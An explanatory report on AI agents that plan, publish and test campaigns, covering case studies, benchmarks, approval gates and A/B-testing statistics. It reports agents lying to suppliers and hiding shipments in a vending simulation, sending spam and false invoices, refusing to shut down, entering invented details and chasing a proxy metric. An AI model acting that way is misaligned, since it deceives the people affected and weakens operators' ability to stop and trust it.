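# AI agents that plan, send and test their own communications, and where human review is needed

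## What does it mean for an agent to run a campaign loop end to end?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, accounts and stored notes, so it can act as well as produce text. Some people now give agents communications work that marketing staff, fundraisers and press officers used to do. This work forms a campaign loop, a repeated cycle of setting an aim, studying an audience, planning, drafting, publishing, measuring and revising. An agent runs the loop end to end when it handles every stage after a person sets the aim. Deployments vary widely in how much of the loop the agent runs and where a person steps in.

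The cycle is much older than AI. Government Communications, the UK government's communications service, teaches it to officials as OASIS: objectives, audience and insights, strategy and ideas, implementation, and scoring and evaluation. Officials start from a policy aim, work out what communication can contribute to it, and carry what they learn in each step into the next. The same five steps apply to both a press plan that takes a few hours and a behaviour-change campaign that costs millions of pounds.

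### One campaign, stage by stage

Suppose the director of a small charity that buys malaria nets sets a goal of 200 new monthly donors by the end of the year. Someone then studies who gave before, who opened the donation page and left, and what put them off. The resulting plan might be to spend £2,000 on social media adverts for young parents and send a series of emails to people who have stopped giving.

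Drafting produces several variants, versions of a message that the charity tests against each other. One email opens with the price of a net, another with a family's story. Publishing means sending the emails and buying the adverts. The charity then measures the response and revises, perhaps by dropping the weaker email or moving money out of adverts.

Measuring a campaign is hard because some results take much longer to appear than others. Government Communications separates outputs (how many people a message reached), outtakes (what they now think, feel or intend) and outcomes (what they did). The charity can count clicks within minutes, but it will not know for a year whether its new donors keep giving. In the meantime, it has to guide the campaign with a proxy metric, a measurable quantity such as cost per sign-up that stands in for what the operator wants. The operator is the person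 or organisation the agent acts for.

Agents have run a real campaign much like this one. AI Village is a public project that gives AI models their own computers and lets them pursue goals on the open web. In 2025, as Tekofsky recounts in *Season 1 Recap*, it set four agents to raise money for a charity of their choice, for about two hours a day over 30 days. They picked Helen Keller International, opened a donation page, started a Twitter account and sent out a press release. They raised $1,481 for that charity and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Visitors helped by talking to the agents in an open chat room, and the organisers had to urge the agents to stop writing progress trackers and do something else.

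For a second fundraiser, in 2026, the organisers closed the chat to people and used newer models, and the agents raised $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human following, since the people who watched the first campaign had also been its main donors. The two totals are therefore weak evidence of whether the newer models were better or worse at fundraising.

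### Three nested loops

"Revising" covers decisions of very different weight, which can be pictured as three nested loops. The message loop is the innermost and fastest. It changes a subject line, an image or an opening sentence, and can run many times a day. The plan loop surrounds it and changes the audience, the channel or the budget. The aim loop is the outermost, where the charity asks whether it should be seeking monthly donors at all, or would do more good by looking for one large grant.

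The diagram in Government Communications' *Guide to Campaign Planning OASIS Framework* (2020) has two feedback arrows, one for improving implementation and one for refreshing the approach after each phase of the campaign. They correspond roughly to the message loop and the plan loop. The campaign's aim comes from outside these loops, from government policy or an organisation's priorities.

When people call an agent "fully autonomous", they usually mean that it runs the message loop and the plan loop. Tekofsky writes of "full autonomy" in the 2026 fundraiser, but the organisers had already decided to hold one. The marketing consultant Liapakis, in *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month*, likewise chose the aim, the target cost and the budget before letting the agent run the ads. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, describes a future fully autonomous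 system for covert politics as one that continuously improves its narratives and tactics, a description that does not include deciding which cause to serve.

The boundary of the aim loop is unclear, though. The AI Village agents chose their own charity, which is part of an aim. After the first fundraiser they also chose their next goal, which was to write a story and share it with 100 people in person, but only because the organisers had decided to let them.

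An aim can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. If the net charity judges its agent only on cost per sign-up, the cheapest sign-ups may come from people who want to enter a prize draw and will never donate. The director would still believe that the campaign was recruiting donors, when it was mostly recruiting prize-draw entrants.

### What an agent adds to a text generator

A chatbot can write the charity's email, but a person still runs the loop by copying the email into the mailing system, sending it, reading the results and asking the chatbot for another draft. An agent can take over those steps because it has tools, access to accounts, memory between sessions and feedback from its past actions.

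Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. The field has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, uses four working criteria instead of a definition. An agent must work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change its surroundings as well as converse, and adapt to new tasks. To meet the goal criterion, it must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.

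Tools are the functions that a model can call, such as a query to a web analytics service or a command that publishes an advert. Account access determines whose name and money those commands use. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it decides the steps itself). An agent with permission only to read the donor database cannot change a record in it, however much freedom it has to plan. An agent that follows a rigid script has little autonomy, but it can still do a lot of damage if it has access to the whole mailing list.

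Memory is usually a set of notes that the agent writes in one session and reads in the next. Feedback means that the agent sees the resulting clicks, replies and donations and uses them to decide what to do next.

Any of these can fail while the others work. During the 2025 fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set out to thank donors by email. It opened its Gmail account and drafted the message, but it had no address to send it to, so it invented one. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 noted which discussion threads to skip because the agents there were talking in circles. When it later condensed its notes, it turned that sensible reminder into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

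Feedback seems to have been the weakest part of the 2026 campaign. The agents addressed most of their promotion to other AI systems. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The agents kept publishing at enormous volume and apparently adjusted very little based on whether anyone was donating.

Older marketing software can also act without a person present. A scheduler sends a charity's December appeal on the date a person chose. A rule-based system sends a reminder to anyone who has not given for twelve months, and many such products can test two subject lines and send the better one to the rest of the list. This is already a narrow message loop, but a person wrote both subject lines and the rule for choosing between them. The software cannot write a third subject line in response to complaints, or conclude that the charity should stop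 using email.

Olejnik draws a similar contrast between earlier political bots, which followed rigid scripts or templates, and language models, which keep a consistent voice while adapting to the conversation. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of influence campaigns, adds that agents can now also have memory, tools and platform accounts. The division is less clear in ordinary companies, where most deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy, according to IMDA.

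### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers ranked degrees of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back through the levels now used for self-driving cars to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

Olejnik's scale for influence operations has three modes. In manual use, people direct all the writing and the model is an aid. In semi-automated use, the model generates text within fixed parameters while people oversee strategy and review the output. A fully automated system generates, adapts and responds in a continuous loop, often using feedback to refine what it publishes. According to Olejnik, people still approved the content in 2025 and bots carried out scripts. Olejnik forecasts semi-autonomous systems in the near term, with people still choosing targets and tactics,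 and fully autonomous systems in the medium term.

The experiments behind this forecast cover a small part of the campaign loop. Olejnik had four language models, small enough to run on a good home computer, write 11,520 replies to 180 discussion threads from a Reddit debating forum. The models wrote as eight invented political characters, and one of the four also scored how well each reply fitted its character. Nobody posted the replies or measured their effect on readers. Olejnik writes that influence operations can now run "end-to-end", but the evidence covers only drafting and automatic quality control. Olejnik argues that the remaining steps need integration work rather than a new capability. That may well be right, but these experiments did not test it.

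*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple task.

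The charity has to decide how closely its fundraiser will supervise the agent. She can read and approve every email before it goes out. She can let the agent send emails while she watches the results and interrupts if something looks wrong. Or she can set the target of 200 donors and come back in December. The agent may be the same in all three cases.

As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to move from approving its individual actions towards supervising it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Newer users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this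 as a change in how people oversee the agent rather than a loss of interest in overseeing it.

That reading is reasonable for software, where a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but it fits campaigns poorly. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled to be irreversible, but nearly half of that sample came from software engineering, and its example of an irreversible action was an email to a customer. A campaign consists largely of such actions. If the fundraiser interrupts after seeing a false claim in an email, she stops the next batch, but the people in the first batch have already read it.

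A person can review the agent's plan without reading every message. Claude Code, for example, has a setting in which the agent presents its whole plan, and the user edits and approves it before any work starts. With a similar setting at the charity, a person would control the plan loop and leave the message loop to the agent.

### Approval gates, audits and limits

A checkpoint is any point where a person can approve, change or stop what an agent does. An approval gate is a checkpoint that blocks an action until a person approves it. IMDA describes one at Dayos, an automation company in Singapore that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. For about 30% of requests, such as a failed connection between two systems, the agent finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it is applied.

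A sampled audit is human review of a selected share of an agent's output, usually after the agent has acted. Dayos uses one for the simplest 60% of requests, such as password resets. The agent handles these without an engineer, and every two weeks a reviewer checks a cross-section of its work. The company accepts the delay because it can reverse every action in this group. A charity that audited its emails this way could correct later messages, but would have to apologise for errors in those already sent.

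Operating limits are set in advance on an agent's budget, audience, channels, claims and permissions, and the agent may act within them without asking. The AI Village organisers set one for the 2026 fundraiser, a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to people, which the agent gemini-3-1-pro described in a progress post, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026). Limits work even when no one is available to review the agent's actions, provided that something enforces them. IMDA recommends building human approval requirements into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction that exists only in its prompt.

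A checkpoint may protect the operator, the audience or both. A cap on advertising spend protects the charity's money but not the people who see the adverts. The AI Village rule spares strangers from unwanted messages, though it probably reduces donations. If a person has to confirm the claim that £5 buys a net, donors are less likely to be misled and the charity is less likely to face a complaint.

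These interests can conflict, so it matters what the reviewer has been told to look for. A fundraiser who checks emails only for tone and cost may approve one that works because it exaggerates. Recipients can do little beyond unsubscribing or complaining, and often they will not know that an agent wrote to them, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

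## Can an agent plan and run an ordinary campaign on its own?

Agents can run an advertising account for weeks with little human attention. In the trials published so far, they have mostly missed their targets, and people helped them more than a reader would guess from the headlines. One of the most detailed reports is by Liapakis, who gave Claude Code $1,500 and control of a Meta advertising account in January 2026.

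### A month of adverts on Meta

The product was Growth Computer, a small newsletter about AI and marketing. Liapakis asked for qualified subscribers at the lowest possible cost, ideally under $2.50 per lead (someone who signs up). The agent could make advert images, build variants of the landing page and look up its own analytics. It published and managed the adverts through Meta's API, the interface that lets other software operate an account.

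Every morning Liapakis typed one command to start a new session. The model had no memory of earlier sessions, so the agent began by having a helper process read and summarise all the logs so far. It then fetched Meta's figures for that day, the previous day, the past week and the whole trial. It made its decisions in a fixed format, carried them out, updated the logs and saved everything. On some days it decided to do nothing. By the end, the logs ran to more than 5,500 lines.

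The entry for day 12 shows what these records contained. An advert that looked like a whiteboard sketch was bringing in leads for $1.29 each. The agent raised the daily budget from $50 to $60 because the cost had stayed below target for three days. It rated its confidence as medium-high, since the sample was still small. It also wrote that the budget should go back to $50 if the seven-day cost per lead rose above $3. Any later session could read the entry and check the new figures against that condition.

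The 20% increase followed a preset rule. Another rule capped the cost per lead at $8, and the agent paused two formats that reached the cap in the first week. It tested about 50 variants in eight categories, including magazine covers, cardboard signs and screenshots of tweets. The plainest adverts, which looked like a whiteboard or a notebook page, did best. The winning version offered a free "skills pack" as well as the newsletter and had the words "For Growth Marketers" in the picture.

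The agent spent $1,493 and brought in 243 leads, at $6.14 each. At the target price, the same money would have bought 597. Liapakis accepts that the trial failed by its own definition, but argues that nobody would sack a new employee or an agency over such a month, given a new account and a niche Australian audience. That may be true, but no person ran a matching campaign with the same budget, so the trial can't show whether $6.14 was a good price for this newsletter. Liapakis also runs a consultancy that builds AI tools for marketing teams, which is a reason for some caution, though he is frank about what went wrong and calls the results "directional, not definitive".

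### How much did the person do?

Liapakis writes that the morning command was the only human input for 31 days. The rest of the article contradicts this.

The command itself hardly matters, since it took about two minutes a day, or an hour over the month, and a scheduler could have sent it. Liapakis estimates that a human media buyer would have spent one to two hours a day on the same account.

The discovery on day 16 matters much more. Many of the leads turned out to be cleaning companies, recruitment agencies and others who would never pay for the product. The agent had had a tool since day 1 that could show who was signing up, but nobody had looked. In one passage, the agent seems to have found this out by itself. In another, Liapakis writes that it had no concept of lead quality "until I forced the issue on Day 16". If the second version is right, a person made the campaign's most important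 correction.

After 21 days, Liapakis also changed the sign-up form to accept only work email addresses, and the cost per lead jumped to more than $50. He removed the requirement a few days later, but the account never fully recovered. He notes the irony that the trial's worst drop followed a human intervention.

But the new form cannot explain the whole shortfall. Even if all 243 leads had arrived in the first 21 days and the last ten days had used up $60 a day, the first 21 days would still have cost about $893, or $3.67 a lead. The form also turned away people with personal addresses, so some rise in the cost per lead came with getting the better leads that Liapakis wanted. Why the cost stayed high afterwards is less clear. Meta's system may have needed a steady supply of sign-ups to learn whom to show the adverts to, but the trial can't confirm this.

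The work divided roughly as follows between the person, the agent and the advertising platform.

| Stage | Liapakis | The agent | Meta's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Chose the product, the budget and the target cost | | |
| Audience | Wanted growth marketers at large start-ups | Named growth marketers in the adverts | Chose which users saw each advert |
| Plan | Gave the agent its core rules | Paused formats and raised the daily budget | |
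| Drafting | Ruled out typos and encouraged variety | Made about 50 variants | |
| Publishing | Started each session | Published through the API | Showed some adverts and withheld others |
| Measuring | Raised the question of lead quality | Read the cost figures every day | Credited leads to adverts, sometimes wrongly |
| Revising | Changed the sign-up form and changed it back | Wrote new adverts and new rules for itself | |

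The agent therefore ran the message loop almost alone. In the plan loop it controlled the budget day to day, but a person seems to have noticed that the campaign was reaching the wrong people.

### Where the strategy went wrong

The brief called for *qualified* subscribers, but the agent tried to reduce the cost per subscriber, whether qualified or not. Like the charity's prize-draw entrants, the cleaning companies were counted as successes although they were not the people the campaign wanted. Liapakis does not say how many of the 243 leads were unsuitable. If a third were, each suitable lead cost about $9.20, and the campaign was further from its target than it appears from the headline figure.

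The agent had the data to discover this in the first week. Its routine included fetching the cost figures every morning, but not checking who had signed up. A rule to read the latest 20 sign-ups twice a week would probably have exposed the problem by day 4. Human marketers make the same mistake, as Liapakis says, but an agent makes it faster and with more confidence.

Once the problem was in the open, the agent devised what its logs called the "Local Pizza Shop Test". If a pizza shop owner who wanted more customers would click on the advert, it was too general and needed rewriting. On day 20 the cost per lead appeared to fall to $2.26, but this was due to an error in how Meta had matched leads to days and adverts. The agent then made it a rule to use seven-day averages and never trust a single day's figures. (The next section covers how much data it takes to tell a good advert from a lucky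 one.) Nobody had programmed either rule, which suggests that the agent could improve its methods once it knew about its mistakes.

Liapakis also thinks the agent was too cautious. It kept returning to what already worked, whereas a good human strategist would have experimented aggressively for two weeks and then refined the results. The agent's instructions said the trial would end on day 30, which may explain its caution, but this is a guess without a second trial that had no end date. Some caution makes sense near the end of a campaign, when little time remains to use a discovery, but less so at the start. The agent did, however, try more than ten formats in its first week.

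Liapakis suggests fixing this by leaving out the end date and describing the campaign as ongoing. That would not suit a charity's December appeal, where the agent has to work to the end date. The director could instead require the agent to experiment by reserving a share of the budget for untried ideas.

### What an agent needs before it can run a campaign

The trial worked mechanically for 31 days because the agent had write access, meaning permission to change things in the account as well as read them. Austin Lau, a growth marketer at Anthropic, uses the same product, Claude Code, without write access. It helps Lau write and refine copy for Google adverts, then exports the copy to a file ready for uploading. This saves a great deal of time, but the campaign stops whenever Lau is away.

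The logs were equally important, because they gave the agent a memory of earlier sessions that it otherwise lacked. A person could read them too. The agent also needed data that arrived soon enough to act on. Clicks and sign-ups appear within hours, but the newsletter had no paying customers during the trial, so the agent had no data on whether its readers would ever be worth $6.14.

Budget rules let Liapakis leave the account unattended. The trial could lose at most $1,500, and the $8 ceiling kept the agent from spending heavily on a failing format. A rule against reaching the wrong audience is harder to write than a spending rule, because the account already tracks spending, but someone has to define the right audience first.

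Liapakis had tried to build a similar agent about a year earlier with n8n, a tool for linking software together, but gave up because the models available then could not sustain tasks over days or weeks.

The organisational conditions are less obvious, and the trial met them only in part. The agent needed a clear aim, but the one it had was incomplete. It also needed an owner, someone responsible for the result who would notice when the metric no longer matched the aim. Liapakis did notice, but halfway through. Finally, it needed records of everyone's actions. When a person changes the form, the price or the website in the middle of a campaign, the agent's figures no longer mean the same thing, so the person's change belongs in the same log as the agent's decisions.

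### What Meta and Google already automate

The agent worked on top of another automated system. In Google's Performance Max campaigns, launched in 2021, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, some text and images, and hints about likely customers. Google's software then sets the bids, chooses where to advertise, such as in search results, on YouTube or in Gmail, and combines the text and images into adverts. Meta's Advantage+ campaigns, launched in 2022, also choose audiences and placements and shift money towards the adverts that perform best. Both companies also offer tools that generate text and images.

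This leaves the advertiser to decide what to sell, what to claim about it, how much to spend and which event counts as a success. The last choice is easy to overlook, but if the advertiser chooses sign-ups, the platform will find people who sign up, whether or not they ever buy anything. Liapakis's agent had the same problem, and it optimised for the same measure on top of the platform's own optimisation.

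Meta's system also kept the agent from learning how people would have reacted to most of its ideas. It did not show most of the formats from the first week, and later it did not show four of the five adverts that the agent had written to put off unsuitable readers. Meta was therefore partly responsible for both the cheap leads in week 2 and the expensive ones later.

### Running a shop

An agent needs more than a good advertising routine to carry out a longer plan. Liapakis took the idea for the trial from Project Vend, in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests agents on real and simulated businesses. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for less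 than they cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it placed an order. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

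Anthropic counts procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius used to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery time, but new instructions required it to check both before replying. Prices and waiting times went up, but the quotes became realistic. A similar procedure would have helped with the newsletter, where nobody had told the agent to check who was signing up.

Supervision by another agent helped much less. Anthropic added another Claude agent as chief executive to set sales targets and rule on requests for discounts and other favours. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The same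 difficulty is likely when one agent checks another agent's campaign.

People did much of the work. They delivered the goods and filled the shelves, and Claudius had to go to a person before every purchase because it had no access to a payment interface. They also stepped in when its judgement failed. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Profits also improved partly because the customers, who were Anthropic's own staff, had grown tired of haggling.

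The results were worse with less friendly customers. Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

A later Andon Labs agent called Vendo resisted this kind of pressure better. In June 2026, journalists at Fortune (2026) tried to trick it with a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues, and it refused. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. It also refused a request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. That may have been the right answer to a customer, but it means that an owner should be able to stop the agent without its agreement.

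### A simulated year

Tests in real shops are slow and no two shops are alike, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine. Without human help, it searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, fills the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

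GPT-6 Astra leads the published Vending-Bench ranking with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports a balance of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. The best scores have risen by roughly $800 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra makes about a quarter of that amount, but the estimate is not the result of a person playing the game.

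Vending-Bench is good evidence that an agent can pursue one aim consistently for a long time. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding cheap supplies. But the benchmark has little to do with persuading the public. Sales depend on factors such as price, season, weather and day of the week, while a campaign planner has to deal with people who read a message, misunderstand it, complain about it or tell their friends.

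The suppliers do read messages, and several models lied to them. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 recorded in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these were not memory errors.

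Under its instructions, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year counts. An advertising agent with a similar instruction might invent a discount or a satisfied customer. It would not have to lie to do well, since Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. But nobody can tell from the bank balance alone which model was honest.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise the business is not real. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. It recalled reading the paper about the benchmark, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. The low score may therefore reflect its suspicion more than its ability to run a business.

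CEO-Bench, a simulation from Princeton University, is closer to the work of a marketing director. The agent runs an invented software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, divides the advertising budget between channels, pays for research and negotiates with large clients. The task is difficult because costs fall due at once while revenue arrives weeks later, and because the agent has to infer how satisfied its customers are from cancellations and complaints. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, most of the models went bankrupt, and a simple set of fixed rules with no AI beat nearly all of them.

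Liapakis's agent handled these conditions worst. It responded well to a number it received every morning but dealt poorly with problems it had to look for.

### Skill at parts of the job

Two other kinds of test isolate abilities that a planner needs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

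For a campaign, this is mainly evidence about drafting and production, because the client in a freelance project has already decided what to commission. An agent may produce an excellent promotional video for a charity without knowing whether the charity needed one or what to do if nobody watches it.

Forecasting is closer to strategy, because choosing a plan means predicting what it will achieve. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, a contest open to both people and machines. In a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points.

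On this evidence, an agent can judge the chances of a public event about as well as a professional. But forecasters in these contests answer questions that someone else wrote about events they do not influence. The net charity's director has to predict what would happen if she spent £2,000 on adverts, or on telephone calls to former donors. She will carry out only one plan, so she will never learn how the other would have gone. She also has to think of the telephone calls in the first place, which no forecasting contest tests.

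### Real businesses from scratch

In late 2026 Andon Labs tested agents on *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a task that combines all these skills and includes part of the aim loop. Agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Every business had a bank account, a payment system, a website, a browser and email. The rules banned cold outreach (messages to strangers who had not asked for them) and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

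| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Ranking by profit over three days rewards such caution, just as ranking by cost per lead rewards signing up cleaning companies.

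Claude Fable 5.2 came closest to running a working campaign. It found people who needed funeral programmes printed on the same day and builders who needed energy reports for permits, and reached them through Google adverts, which produced every sale in the trial. About 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for typical campaigns run by people. Fable chose the product, the audience and the message itself, so selling anything to strangers is a real achievement, but its advertising cost more than it brought in.

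Few human founders would be in profit three days after opening either, and Andon Labs did not test human founders for comparison. The experiment supports only the conclusion that current agents can set up a business and its advertising very quickly but do not yet make the advertising profitable. The agents also did not work entirely on their own, although the design allowed no human help. Astra filed 21 requests for help and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the others passed to a person, but twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms.

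The ban on cold outreach probably prevented a lot of harm. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in September in which seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and emailed them so persistently that one recipient complained in public. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it switched to sending strangers invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices and closed the accounts.

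The two trials used different models, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Bottleneck Labs' agents had a clear aim, write access and a budget, but no limits on whom they could contact or what they could claim. The $300 budget offered no protection, because sending an email or an invoice costs almost nothing.

### Raising money without an audience

The agents in the AI Village fundraisers had weeks to plan. The 2026 agents set a goal of $5,000 on their AI Village (2026) donation page and raised $510 from 17 donors. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists among their work a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies, guides for employers who match donations, and a poem that was to unlock at $500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

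The agents also misjudged their progress for weeks. They believed that the previous year's total was $232, a figure from one agent's page, and celebrated when they beat it. The real total was $1,984. The agents kept many records, but none of them had checked this figure. An organiser corrected them on day 378 of the project, when they had raised about $300.

The rule against unsolicited outreach forced a change of plan, which Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) called a major pivot in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*. The organisers later added an approval gate, where agents could ask permission to contact people. A software fault lost every request on the gate's first day, and approvals were still slow after it was fixed. That left the agents with few ways to reach anyone beyond the project's own followers, whose interest, according to Tekofsky, had waned since 2025.

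One such follower, who used the name Minuteandone, did much of the checking for the 2026 campaign. GPT-5.4 assumed it could not open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also noticed that links under the videos were cut off, suggested that the agents build a game, and objected that a tool for generating thank-you letters felt like lying, because the letters did not come from the agents and were not personal. According to AI Digest, the agents fixed the problems each time.

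## Can an agent tell which messages work, and does repetition improve them?

An agent can tell which of two messages works better by sending each to a random group of people, if the groups are large enough. Small campaigns rarely reach enough people, so an agent that rewrites its messages every day is mostly reacting to chance. Repeated rounds of testing and rewriting can help when there is plenty of data, but few experiments have tested more than one round. The results also depend heavily on what the agent measures, because one message may get the most clicks, another may change stated attitudes the most, and a third may have the most effect on lasting behaviour, such as monthly giving.

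### A randomised test of two emails

Suppose the charity's usual email persuades 2.0% of recipients to donate and the agent's new variant would persuade 2.4%, but nobody knows these rates yet. To compare the emails, the agent sends each person one or the other at random, which makes the two groups alike on average in age, income and everything else. If it sent the old email in November and the new one in December, the difference in donations would partly reflect Christmas giving.

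Marketers call this an A/B test. Whoever designs it first chooses two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is how often the test will report a difference between two equally good emails. The power, usually 80%, is how often it will detect a real difference of a given size. A common rule of thumb then gives the number of people needed for each email:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average response rate of the two emails and d is the difference between their rates. The 16 comes from the two error rates. With p = 0.022 and d = 0.004, the charity needs about 21,500 people per email, or 43,000 in all. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

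At 1,000 emails a day, the test would take 43 days. An agent that replaced both emails every morning could send each one to only 500 people, and could expect about 10 donations from the old email and 12 from the new one. It would have roughly a 7% chance of finding a significant difference. On about three days in ten, the weaker email would bring in more donations than the better one. A one-day test would work reliably only if the new email raised the response rate from 2% to more than 5%.

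Liapakis's advertising agent had even less data. Its 243 leads came from about 50 variants, an average of five each. Chance alone would often give one variant two leads and another eight.

### Fifty variants and a false winner

An agent can write fifty variants almost as easily as two. Suppose it tests each of the fifty against the charity's usual email at the 5% level, and none is actually better or worse. On average, 2.5 of them will show a significant difference, and about half of those will look like improvements. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one spurious difference would be about 92%.

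The winner will also look much better than it is. If each variant goes to 500 people and the true response rate is 2%, the luckiest of the fifty will typically bring in 17 or 18 donations instead of the expected 10. An agent with a memory may then record that emails opening with a child's name get a 3.5% response, and use that finding to write the next fifty. When the rate falls back to 2%, the agent may look for a cause, such as donor fatigue, that does not exist.

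One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of variants. This keeps the chance of any false winner below 5%, but the charity would then need about 46,000 people per email. Testing the apparent winner again on new people usually takes fewer people, and a variant that won by chance will probably lose its lead.

Checking the results too often causes a similar problem. If the agent looks at a test ten times and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the rate of false alarms rises from 5% to about 19%. People make such mistakes too. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics* cites research by Ron Berman, Christophe Van den Bulte and others, which found that 57% of marketers analysed their test data incorrectly. An agent that reads its figures every morning needs either a fixed end date for each test or a statistical method that allows for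 repeated looks.

An agent can help with testing without doing the statistics itself. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe an agent that retrieves test results, checks them and looks for faults in the set-up. They leave the calculations to conventional software because language models can invent things and give different answers to the same question. The people running the experiment decide whether to launch.

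### Bandit algorithms

An A/B test sends half the people the weaker email until it ends. A bandit algorithm instead shifts traffic towards the variants that seem to be doing better. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. Thompson sampling, a widely used version, works like this:

1. Keep two counts for each email, one of people who donated and one of people who did not. Start both at one.
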